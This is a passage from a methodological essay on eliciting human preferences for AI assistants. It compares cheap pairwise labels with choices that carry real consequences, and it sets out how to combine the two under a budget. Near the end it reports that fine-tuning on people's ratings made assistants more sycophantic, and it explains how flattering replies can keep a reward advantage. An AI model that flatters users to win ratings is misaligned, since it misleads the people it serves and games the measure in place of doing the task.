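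The researchers then predicted all 750 choices with simple scoring rules. Weights based on people's rankings got 57.7% right, equal weights 58.9% and weights based on behaviour 61.3%. The ranking-based weights got only nine fewer choices right than equal weights, and people ranked effort a close second to urgency (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06), so the rankings and choices were not complete opposites. Participants may also have been right that urgency mattered. They seemed keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, and such differences can cancel out in an average. The study was too small to settle this. Nobody received any help with an email, so the gap between rankings and choices can't be a difference between unpaid judgements and choices with real consequences.

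In PRISM, priorities about safety did not predict a preference for cautionary phrases, at least partly because the measures were mismatched. Ruth's click and her tax-form decision had the same problem, because she was answering a different question with each.

Noise is the easiest of the four to overlook, but it can change which option wins because random errors don't always cancel out. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer the agreeable assistant and 40 prefer the blunt one so strongly that they always pick it. If the question is clear, 90% of the first group pick their favourite, and the agreeable assistant wins with 54 votes. If the question is confusing, only 55% of them do, and the agreeable assistant loses with 33 votes, even though nobody's preference has changed.

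In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) calculated how much two measures of the same stable preference can differ because of noise. Economists had long observed that people look more cautious when they choose between lotteries than when they put a value on them, and many concluded that people have no fixed preferences. Across 323 earlier experiments, only 20% of the results were clearly outside the range that noise and differences between people could produce, even under the researchers' strictest assumptions. Data in which the same people had both chosen between lotteries and valued them allowed a sharper test. Under further statistical assumptions, that test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 comparisons, but choices were the more cautious measure only about half the time. The researchers therefore advise collecting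 both measures from the same people.

Noise also weakens correlations. If two measures each correlate at 0.5 with a repeat of themselves, they will correlate at only about 0.5 with each other, even when they measure exactly the same preference. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, corrected for this noise in repeated paid surveys of Caltech students. The correction substantially changed the results of three classic experiments, and the researchers warn that uncorrected noise can make a familiar effect look like a new discovery.

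### An experiment to tell them apart

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Each participant would bring 26 small jobs from her own week that either of two assistants could do. She would pick an assistant for each of 13 jobs and write instructions for an agent that will pick assistants for her, such as "the blunt one for anything with numbers in it, otherwise the agreeable one". The order of the two tasks should be random, because people in the lottery experiment could see their choices while they wrote.

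For a random half of the participants, agents may really use these answers to assign some of the other 13 jobs. The other half do the same tasks with the same wording, but know that their answers will have no effect. Everyone then picks an assistant for the other 13 jobs, with the same chance that a pick will count. The researcher counts how many of these final picks an agent can predict from each person's instructions and from their earlier choices.

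In a hypothetical study, unpaid instructions predict 62% of the final picks and unpaid choices 72%, while paid instructions predict 68% and paid choices 74%. The gap between instructions and choices is ten points without stakes and six with them. Missing stakes would therefore account for four points of the ten-point gap, and the other six would need another explanation.

A few additions help with that:

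| Addition | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI writes a second set of instructions from Ruth's choices | They predict better than her own, even when hers are paid | Poor self-knowledge, or trouble putting it into words |
| Ruth says what she means by "blunt" and rates both assistants for it | Her instructions predict better when the agent uses her ratings | Mismatched measures |
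| Some of the final jobs come up again | Her repeat rate is not much higher than the match rate | Noise |

Varying the repeats can reveal more. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating an item in a later session to find people with no real opinion, rewording it to find opinions that depend on the phrasing, and changing the order of the options to find people who click without reading. Repeating some jobs both on the same day and a week later, as Keswani and colleagues did with kidney patients, helps distinguish momentary slips from changes of mind. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (King, 2024) recommends adding just one repeated question to a choice survey to estimate how much error the answers contain.

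The experiment also needs fewer people if everyone gives both instructions and choices. If match rates vary as much as they did in the lottery experiment, about 750 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect of stakes on the gap. If each person gave only instructions or only choices, the experiment would need about 3,000 people for the same chance.

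## When real consequences cannot be arranged or should not decide

A researcher can let an assistant do Ruth's small jobs for a week, but Ruth also has views about AI that no experiment can act on:

- Harm to other people. She may think that an AI system for allocating kidneys should favour parents of young children. No ethics board would let a researcher give a kidney to the patient she picked.
- Rare emergencies. She may want an assistant to call an ambulance even if the user forbids it, but the occasion may never arise.
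- Effects over years. A one-month study can't show her what it is like to have confided in a chatbot since childhood.
- Rules for a whole society. If AI systems must report suspected crimes to the police, they must do so for everyone, so a researcher can't give Ruth one rule and her neighbour another.

The simplest substitute for real consequences is to describe the outcome in detail. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh income against a longer life or easier work. They showed about 3,000 Americans pairs of short stories, each about one person's whole life, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. This meant people did not have to judge small changes in the risk of death, which they do badly. The researchers also gave the pairs to GPT-5.4, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another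 person's choice did. A developer could use the same method with stories about growing up with a chatbot. But the model's success shows only that it can predict which life people say they would prefer, and nobody can check whether people would feel the same after living that life.

### Surveys that may decide something

A survey can have consequences even if nobody receives a prize. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, call a question consequential if people believe their answers may influence a decision they care about. If they don't believe this, any answer is as good for them as any other, so economic theory gives no basis for predicting what they will say.

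Suppose a company asks its users whether the assistant should report credible threats of violence to the police, and promises to do what the majority wants. A user's "yes" can only make the rule more likely, so she should say yes if she wants the rule and no if she doesn't. Under certain conditions, a single yes-or-no question about something that will apply to everyone is incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by answering truthfully.

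Adding a third option can give people a reason not to vote for their first choice. Suppose the company offers automatic reporting, reporting after a human has reviewed the case, and no reporting. Ruth likes human review best and automatic reporting least. If she expects hardly anyone else to choose human review, she does better to vote for no reporting, because that could stop automatic reporting from winning.

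Surveys about new products have a different problem. If the company asks whether Ruth would pay $10 a month for an assistant without adverts, a "yes" makes the company more likely to offer one without committing her to buy it, so she has a reason to say yes even if she probably won't buy it. With donations, what people actually give is misleading too, because they may give less than a cause is worth to them and let others pay. Carson and Groves therefore object to treating the gap between promised and actual donations as the survey's error.

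They also reject most of the experiments on hypothetical bias, which compare real payments with answers that participants know will have no effect. They call these experiments "completely useless" for judging surveys that do have an effect, and point out that polls taken shortly before an election usually predict the vote well. By the same reasoning, though, the experiments are relevant to pairwise labels. Ruth's clicks influence an assistant, but if she doesn't know which one or never expects to use it, her answer makes no difference to her.

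*Truth in Consequentiality* reports a field experiment in which people made decisions about public goods, some financially binding and others with no direct financial consequences. Its results suggest that people can answer a survey truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. That may be hard to achieve when a company surveys a million users. People may also need to believe that they will bear the policy's downsides, which *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation* (2015) treats as separate from believing that the survey will influence policy. In the police example, the downsides might be a higher subscription price or some false reports about innocent users.

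Researchers often ask people whether they think a survey will have any influence and compare the answers of those who do and don't, but this can mislead. Whitehead and Cockerill surveyed people in North Carolina about water conservation and found that belief in the survey's influence was related to how people voted in it. Perhaps people who like a policy find it easier to believe it will happen. A company could avoid this problem by promising a random half of its users that the result will be binding, provided it keeps the promise.

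### Warnings, doubts and promises

When a survey's results can't affect any decision, researchers can try to correct the exaggeration in people's answers. One method is a warning script, which economists call "cheap talk". Before the question, people read that others say yes in surveys more often than they do when they have to pay. Carson and Groves complain that no formal model explains why this should work. Some people may take the script as a hint that the product is disappointing, or that others won't pay their share. Carson and Groves prefer a softer script that asks people to make sure they could afford the payment. They also point out that researchers tend to count any script that lowers the estimate as a success, whether or not the lower estimate is right.

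Another method is to ask people who say yes how sure they are, and to count the unsure ones as saying no. Suppose 60 of 100 users say they would pay for a more private assistant, and 40 of those 60 are sure, so the researcher reports 40%. If 45 would really pay, the correction is slightly too large. A looser definition of "sure" might give 45, but the researcher could learn that only from a real sale.

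This correction is hard to apply to a choice between two assistants, because neither choice counts as a "no". The researcher could drop everyone who is unsure, but that would remove people with mild preferences, who may lean towards a different assistant from people with strong preferences.

Little, Broadbent and Berrens, in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, analysed 220 comparisons of real and hypothetical answers. About 61% of the comparisons they collected showed a statistically significant gap. They estimated how features of a study changed the chance of finding one:

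| Feature of the study | Change in the chance of a significant gap |
|---|---|
| Correction for certainty | −68 points |
| Warning script | −44 points |
| Vote on a public good | −31 points |
| Open question about the value of a public good | −34 points |
| Yes-or-no question about giving to a public good | No clear change |

The figures in the last three rows are relative to yes-or-no questions about private goods. The result for votes and the lack of improvement for donations both fit Carson and Groves's theory. But open questions did about as well as votes, which their argument about a single yes-or-no vote gives no reason to expect.

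These estimates don't show how much of the exaggeration each method removes, because Little and colleagues counted only whether a gap was statistically significant. A method could do well and still leave a gap too small for the study to detect. Atozou and colleagues, who measured the size of the bias, also found that such techniques reduce it, but they work better for private goods than for public ones. That difference matters here because many of the questions to which researchers cannot attach real consequences are about rules that would apply to everyone.

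A third option is an honesty oath, in which participants sign a promise to answer truthfully, in the hope that they will dislike breaking it. Little and colleagues' analysis has no category for oaths, so it gives no comparable figure for their effect. An oath may stop Ruth from exaggerating, but she could read the warning, sign the oath, feel sure of her answer and still be wrong about what she would do in an emergency.

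### Five mice in one cage and one in another

A researcher can also replace the large choice with a smaller real one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) did this for the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Students in a laboratory saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

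Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, harming one mouse to spare five. Of another 83 who only read about the situation, 66% said they would press it. The real setting made people more willing to act, cutting the refusal rate by about half, from 34% to 16%.

All the students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas about people. Their answers predicted what students said about the imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what students did at the cages. Critics tested the difference between these two relationships and found that it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to settle this. Students in the laboratory had judged the dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while the others went straight from the dilemmas to the imaginary mice, which probably made the others' answers more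 consistent.

The students also didn't fully believe that the real choice was real. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results, but many of the others must have had doubts too.

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), a follow-up from the same research group, each of 794 participants decided whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or to give it to a third volunteer instead. According to the paper, answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted these decisions. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". The participants' reasons help explain why, because a standard trolley question wouldn't reveal them. Some thought that pain was easier to bear in company, and others didn't want to be responsible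 for choosing the victim.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the victims with other participants' $1 bonuses. For example, a participant could let an imaginary trolley destroy five bonuses or divert it to destroy one. The 301 participants had answered questions about imaginary deaths four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen fewer deaths were more likely to choose fewer lost bonuses, so the earlier answers had some predictive value. Dickinson calls for replications with different stakes, because a dollar is a small loss. He describes the results of the mouse experiments, which now include a 2025 replication, as mixed.

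The three experiments suggest that imagined choices are informative about real ones but miss some of what influences people when the choice is real. None of them shows how people would decide about kidneys, but a researcher can get a little closer to that without deceiving or hurting anyone. Bostyn and Roets describe an experiment by Gold, Colman and Pulford in which participants' choices determined the distribution of donated meals, and children received extra meals whatever the participants chose. Similarly, a researcher could let participants' rules for ranking patients decide how an AI system divides a real donation between charities for different groups of kidney patients. Bostyn and Roets object that withholding a benefit is different from inflicting harm, but allocating a scarce kidney is arguably more like withholding a benefit.

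### The same two patients, six times

Even a good stand-in can't give a lasting answer if people's views keep changing. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, on average between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from their most common answer.

That is less stable than it sounds. Someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from their own most common answer only 34% of the time on average, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their view. The participants were probably also more careful than most, since two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks dropped out before completing three sessions.

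Real stakes could help if people changed their answers because they weren't paying attention, and some probably weren't. The researchers sorted participants by how stable their answers and their apparent way of deciding were. The 153 who were relatively unstable in both spent less time on their decisions than the 55 whose answers varied but whose way of deciding stayed much the same.

Carelessness doesn't explain all the changed answers. People changed their answers more often when they took more of the patients' characteristics into account, and those who deliberated longer were slightly less consistent. In the hardest pairs, four characteristics favoured one patient and four favoured the other. If Ruth finds two patients equally deserving, she has no reason to give the same answer twice, however much depends on it.

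Other people were apparently simplifying. Those with the most stable answers came to rely more heavily on whatever they considered most important. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from people working out their beliefs, and that the choices alone can't show which it was.

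Choices can also be unstable when they have real consequences. Most participants in Agranov and Ortoleva's lottery experiment changed at least one answer, even though one of their answers would count. In the experiment with human volunteers, about a third reversed their decision when they faced it again, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Paying them to be consistent would have discouraged them from changing their minds for a moral reason.

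Error rates for models trained on the kidney answers were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. A developer could show people their contradictory answers and ask them to choose one and explain why, instead of raising the stakes.

### When a real choice is a bad guide

Real choices, the standard for judging the substitutes so far, can be a poor guide to what is good for a person, or even to what she wants on reflection. Ruth may decide in the morning that she wants the blunt assistant, yet open the agreeable one every night after an argument. Her nightly choice has real consequences. So does failing to wear a seatbelt, which Abdel Haq and colleagues give as an example of people acting against their own values through inattention or a lack of self-control.

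People also make choices based on false information. Economists estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but workers may misjudge the danger, and people who take those jobs may mind danger less than others do. Similarly, some users in Zou's privacy survey didn't know their assistant's training policy. Other users may stay with an assistant simply because it came with their phone.

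Deciding by bids can also be unfair. Suppose a company can improve its assistant's help with either benefit letters or wine. Ninety users would pay $2 each for help with letters, and ten would pay $30 each for help with wine. Wine wins by $300 to $180, although 90% of the users would rather have help with letters. The ten may care more, or they may just have more money. Giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend in the study removes the advantage of wealth, but the tokens show only how each person divides a fixed budget, not whether one person cares more than another.

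People may also choose differently when the stakes are large than when they are small. If a mistake on the tax form could lead to a large fine, Ruth might want a different assistant, or an accountant.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences, however well measured, are the wrong target for AI because they leave out much of what people value and why. It proposes that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. We don't expect doctors to give whichever diagnosis a patient would pay most for, and an assistant that answers medical questions might have similar duties.

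Most of these objections apply to unpaid statements too. An annotator can be tempted by a flattering reply, believe a false one, or click on the longer one out of habit. She also has less reason to check the facts than someone who will use the answer, and nothing stops her from claiming nobler wishes than she has. Pairwise labels do avoid giving richer people more influence, since each annotator's click counts equally, but asking about hypothetical prices can bring that problem back.

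Relying on norms still requires measurement, because someone has to find out which norms people could agree on, and asking them produces more unpaid statements. People might endorse a strict privacy rule and then resent an assistant that can't remember their last conversation. A researcher could have them use an assistant that follows the rule for a month and then ask whether they still support it.

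For some questions, though, a considered judgement may be the right thing to measure. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend research on imaginary dilemmas by arguing that few people ever face such decisions, while many judge those who do. Ruth will never allocate a kidney, but she may have to vote on a system that does. The choice she would make by pressing a button within 20 seconds isn't obviously a better basis for the system's rule than her opinion after hearing the arguments.

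A choice can also be carefully considered and have real consequences. The researcher could ask Ruth in the morning which assistant she wants that night, then make only that one available. If she would choose differently at midnight, the researcher still has to decide which choice to respect, but can at least ask her the next day which she prefers in hindsight.

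## Dividing a budget between cheap labels and consequential choices

In a study of consequential choices, a participant might choose in the morning which of two assistants to use that evening, and then have to keep to that choice. The researcher has to pay for the participant's time, the chosen assistant and the software that blocks the other one. The same money would buy many pairwise labels. Most teams will want both kinds of data, so they need to know what each costs and how to combine the results.

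### Seven minutes to compare two answers

The price of a label depends mainly on how long it takes. *PRISM-X* paid participants £12 an hour for a session of about 52 minutes, or £10.40 per person. Each person gave about 128 judgements, so a judgement cost about 8 pence (11 cents). Many judgements were quick because participants scored the same conversations on several scales. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, labels for short comments cost 8.3 cents each.

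Long answers take more time to read, which makes each label more expensive. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to say which of two responses was better, or about $1.40 per comparison at $12 an hour. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Expert judgements cost more still. The annotators for *JudgmentBench* (2026) spent 242 hours on 3,069 comparisons and scores, time the researchers valued at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement.

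Researchers also pay recruitment fees. Prolific, a platform that many of these studies use, recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and adds a fee of a third for universities and about 43% for companies (*What is your pricing?*). At the recommended minimum, a university therefore pays $16 an hour, or 50 cents for just under two minutes of a participant's time.

Researchers also pay for labels they throw away. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) paid crowdworkers £15 each for 48 judgements about the meaning of "they", or 31 pence per judgement. Only 18 of the 41 workers who claimed expertise in English passed a strict accuracy filter, so each usable judgement cost 71 pence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, discarding unusable judgements made each remaining one 18% more expensive.

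Large developers usually buy labels from specialist companies. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and the buyer often discards much of the first batches.

### What a consequential choice costs

Real stakes can be cheap. For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang paid people $12 on average for 27 minutes. That payment covered 26 lottery choices per person, along with written instructions for an AI agent, a short intelligence test and several other tasks, so each choice cost at most 46 cents. Including Prolific's university fee and the 29 people whose data the researchers removed raises that limit to about 68 cents. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, the bonuses added only about 63 cents per participant.

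Lottery choices are cheap to collect because people can understand a lottery in seconds. Someone choosing between two AI assistants for the next month has to try both first. Suppose this takes half an hour, including a quiz on the rules, at $12 an hour, and one participant in twenty gets a $20 subscription. Each participant then costs $6 for their time and an average of $1 for the prize. The platform's fee brings the total to $9.33, and discarding one person in fifteen brings it to $10 per usable response. The prize accounts for only about an eighth of that. Researchers can't save money by offering the prize instead of a wage, because under Prolific's rules bonuses shouldn't count towards minimum pay.

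Some costs are the same for 50 participants as for 5,000. Ellis and Huang had to program their experiment, get approval from their university's ethics committee and pay each person for the right decision. A team that promises AI assistants instead of money also needs software to deliver them and someone to handle complaints.

If the consequential choice takes no longer than the label, there is little reason to collect labels. A two-minute comparison might cost 50 cents as a label. Adding a one-in-twenty chance of a $10 prize raises the cost to about $1.17 with the fee, so $5,000 buys about 4,300 choices. Dividing the budget is harder when a meaningful choice costs many times as much as a label.

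### Correcting many labels with a few choices

In that case, the researcher can collect labels on many comparisons and attach real consequences to a random subset of them. The researcher then measures the average difference between labels and choices in that subset and corrects the full set of labels by that amount.

The researcher should collect the labels first, then draw a subset of the labellers and tell them that they will get what they pick when they choose again. If people know while labelling that they may get some of their picks, their labels are already consequential choices. It also helps to wait a few days between the two rounds, because people may otherwise repeat their first answers and make the gap between labels and choices look too small.

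Suppose 2,000 people each compare the agreeable assistant with the blunt one, and 62% click on the agreeable one. The researcher randomly selects 400 of them for a real choice. Of these, 240 (60%) had clicked on the agreeable assistant, but only 192 (48%) take it when the choice counts. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 12 = 50%.

The 400 choices alone would have given 48%. The correction adds two points because the subset happened to contain slightly too few people who had clicked on the agreeable assistant. In symbols,

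$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S}(H_j - G_j)$$

where *N* is the number of labelled comparisons, *S* is the random subset of *n* that became consequential, *G* is the prediction from the label and *H* is the real choice. If the labels are biased, the second term cancels the bias on average.

Treating each click as a certain choice overstates how well clicks predict choices. In the example, 70% of the people who had clicked on the agreeable assistant took it (168 of 240), and so did 15% of those who had clicked on the blunt one (24 of 160). It is better to count a click for the agreeable assistant as 0.70 and a click for the blunt one as 0.15. Applied to all 2,000 labels, these rates give an estimate that 49.1% of people would take the agreeable assistant.

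Survey statisticians call this arrangement double sampling or two-phase sampling. They take a cheap measurement on a large sample and an expensive one on a random part of it. In 2023, Angelopoulos and others brought the idea to machine learning as prediction-powered inference, with an AI model's predictions as the cheap measurement. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, points out that the basic formula of prediction-powered inference is the "difference estimator" that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976.

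Economists also have an older method, fitting one statistical model to hypothetical and real choices together. Haghani and colleagues list a study of doctors' prescriptions in which this corrected the scale of the hypothetical answers. Rescaling is not enough if people exaggerate the importance of some qualities more than others.

Riaño also warns about learning the predictions from the same choices used to correct them. This does little harm with two rates and 400 people. But a flexible model can fit the 400 choices so closely that it makes almost no errors on them, and the researcher will then report a margin of error that is far too small. One remedy is to train the model on half the choices and measure its errors on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

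### Spending $5,000

How much the labels help depends on how well they predict the choices. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two and *σ*² the variance of the choices. If each *G* is the best linear prediction from the label, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho^2}{N} + \frac{1-\rho^2}{n}\right)$$

Extra labels reduce the first part and extra choices reduce the second. With a correlation of zero, only the number of choices matters.

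Suppose a label costs $0.50, a consequential choice costs $10 with its label included, and the variance of the choices is 1. Spending a $5,000 budget entirely on consequential choices gives 500 observations, and their mean has a variance of 1/500, or 0.0020.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best mix. In the notation used here, the share of labelled comparisons to make consequential is

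$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_H}\cdot\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}}$$

where $c_G$ is the price of a label ($0.50) and $c_H$ is the extra cost of making the comparison consequential ($9.50). With a correlation of 0.8, the share is about 17%:

| Correlation between labels and choices | Comparisons labelled | Consequential choices among them | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison made consequential | 500 | 500 | 0.0020 |
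| 0.8 | 2,340 | 403 | 0.0012 |
| 0.57 | 1,370 | 454 | 0.0017 |
| 0.3 | 670 | 491 | 0.0020 |

At 0.8, the mix is as precise as about 860 consequential choices, which would cost $8,600. For an assistant that about half of people choose, the margin of error shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 3.3.

At 0.3, the best mix is less than 1% better than making every comparison consequential. The labels are not worth buying, because dropping them altogether saves 50 cents on each choice, which lets the researcher pay for 526 choices and lowers the variance to 0.0019.

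The break-even point follows from the same formulas. Labels are worth buying only if

$$\rho > \frac{2\sqrt{c_G\,c_H}}{c_G + c_H}$$

With labels at 50 cents, this gives:

| Cost of a choice with its label | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| $2 | 0.87 |
| $5 | 0.60 |
| $10 | 0.44 |
| $50 | 0.20 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a lower threshold, which would be 0.22 at these prices. Their rule is for a slightly different decision, whether to skip the expensive measurement for any comparisons when the researcher buys a cheap rating for all of them anyway.

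All this assumes that each comparison comes from a different person. Twenty choices by Ruth are good evidence of what Ruth wants, but weaker evidence of what everyone else wants. If choices by the same person correlate at only 0.1, then 500 choices from 25 people give about as much information as 170 choices from separate people.

### How well a click predicts a choice

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for single clicks. If two options are equally popular, that correlation means people's labels match their real choices 90% of the time. The unpaid snack ratings described earlier predicted 78% of later choices, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57, and snacks are easier to judge than AI answers.

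The repeat judgements in the memory study are consistent with people clicking on their favourite about 80% of the time. Clicks that unreliable would have a correlation of at most 0.6 with perfectly consistent real choices, or 0.36 if the real choices were equally inconsistent. The break-even correlation of 0.44 is between these values, so either cheap labels or consequential choices could be the better use of the budget. A team should measure the correlation before spending most of the money.

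Angelopoulos and colleagues do this by taking the expensive measurement on each of the first 200 comparisons. At $10 each, these would use 40% of the budget, but they also count towards the final estimate. A pilot of 50 would be too small, because if it found a correlation of 0.57, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.76.

Unlike new labels, labels that a developer has already bought for training cost nothing to reuse. With 100,000 of them and a correlation of 0.57 between labels and choices, 500 consequential choices give about as precise an estimate as 740 would without the labels. The choices still have to come from a random subset of the labelled comparisons.

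An AI model's predictions are nearly free too. The hate speech study paid about a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label, and at that price a prediction needs a correlation of only 0.02 to be worth buying alongside a $10 choice. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. That makes them suitable for the correction, which removes bias on average but can't remove noise. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how to divide a fixed budget among several cheap raters that differ in price and accuracy.

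The researcher can also make choices consequential more often where the labels are least reliable, for example by turning 40% of the slight preferences into real choices but only 10% of the strong ones. Each error found among the slight preferences then has to be counted 2.5 times and each error among the strong ones ten times, so that slight preferences aren't overrepresented in the correction.

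Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of targeting on comparisons of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. To estimate how often GPT-4 won with a typical error of 5 percentage points, they needed about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater was itself an AI model, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. A person's click and real choice may be much less alike than those two models' ratings. Targeting also requires a good guess about which labels are wrong, and the researchers found that theirs left a lot of room for improvement. Collecting real choices for a fixed share of comparisons, drawn at random, is therefore the safer default.

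### Four ways to get the correction wrong

The subset may stop being random after the researcher draws it. Some people drop out when they learn that the real choice takes half an hour, and others fail the quiz. Suppose the gap between labels and choices is −5 points among the 80% who pass, and would have been −25 among the 20% who fail. The right correction is −9, but the researcher sees only −5. Comparing the original labels of those who finished with the labels of those who didn't will reveal only part of the problem.

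A second mistake is to reuse a correction on new models or topics. The −12-point correction in the earlier example applies only to those two assistants and the questions people asked them. A new model may be agreeable in a different way, or people may check answers more carefully when the topic is their own health. Reusing a study's plan is safer than reusing its correction. In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers took their sampling rule from comparisons of other models but still bought expensive ratings for the new pair. A badly chosen rule would have made the estimate less precise but would not have biased it.

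Small groups may make too few consequential choices to be measured precisely. If 5% of users are over 75, only about 20 of the 403 consequential choices will come from them. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between labels and choices, the margin of error for that group is about 15 percentage points. Applying a correction estimated from everyone else assumes that older people's labels are wrong in the same way as younger people's, which the researcher doesn't know. The researcher can instead select more people from the group for real choices and give each of them less weight in the overall average.

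The last problem arises when a developer trains a model on the corrected data. The correction fixes the average score but doesn't identify which labels were wrong. Suppose labels overrate flattering replies by one point, and 10% of current replies are flattering. The average error is then 0.1 points. If the developer corrects it by subtracting 0.1 from every score, flattering replies keep their one-point advantage, and training makes them more common. Once 60% of replies are flattering, the average error is 0.6 points, and the old correction still removes only 0.1. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's ratings made the assistants more sycophantic.

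A better approach is to train a model to predict consequential choices from the label and features of the reply, such as its tone and length. An assistant trained on those predictions will still exploit whatever the features leave out. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because a model that predicts labels well doesn't necessarily produce a good assistant. After each round of training, the developer therefore needs a fresh random sample of consequential choices between the new assistant and the old one.

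### When labels alone will do

A team can reasonably rely on labels alone in these cases:

- The labels describe a goal that doesn't depend on what the annotator wants for herself, such as a backflip, or an answer that an expert can check.
- One option leads by far more than stakes are likely to change. If 80% of people click on one assistant and the gap might be 12 points, it would still win with 68%.
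- A mistake would be cheap and soon visible, for example if the team is choosing between two greetings and can switch back next week.
- Nobody can make the choice real, or a considered judgement is what the team wants to measure.

The second case is also cheap to check. If the real share is 68%, about 55 consequential choices give an 80% chance of confirming that the assistant has a majority, and they cost roughly $550. If 55% of people click on it and the real share is 43%, showing that it has lost its majority takes about 390 choices, or $3,900. A team that has a narrow lead and can't afford that many choices should report that it doesn't know which assistant people would choose.

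Consequential choices are most useful when the result is a price or a forecast of how many people will buy. They are also worth paying for when the options differ in something people may overstate their concern for, such as privacy, or something that takes effort to check, such as accuracy. If a real choice costs only two or three times as much as a label, the team should skip the labels and give every choice real consequences.

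Price is a weak reason for a developer about to train on a $500,000 set of labels to collect no choices with real consequences. A thousand such choices at $10 each would add 2% to the cost.
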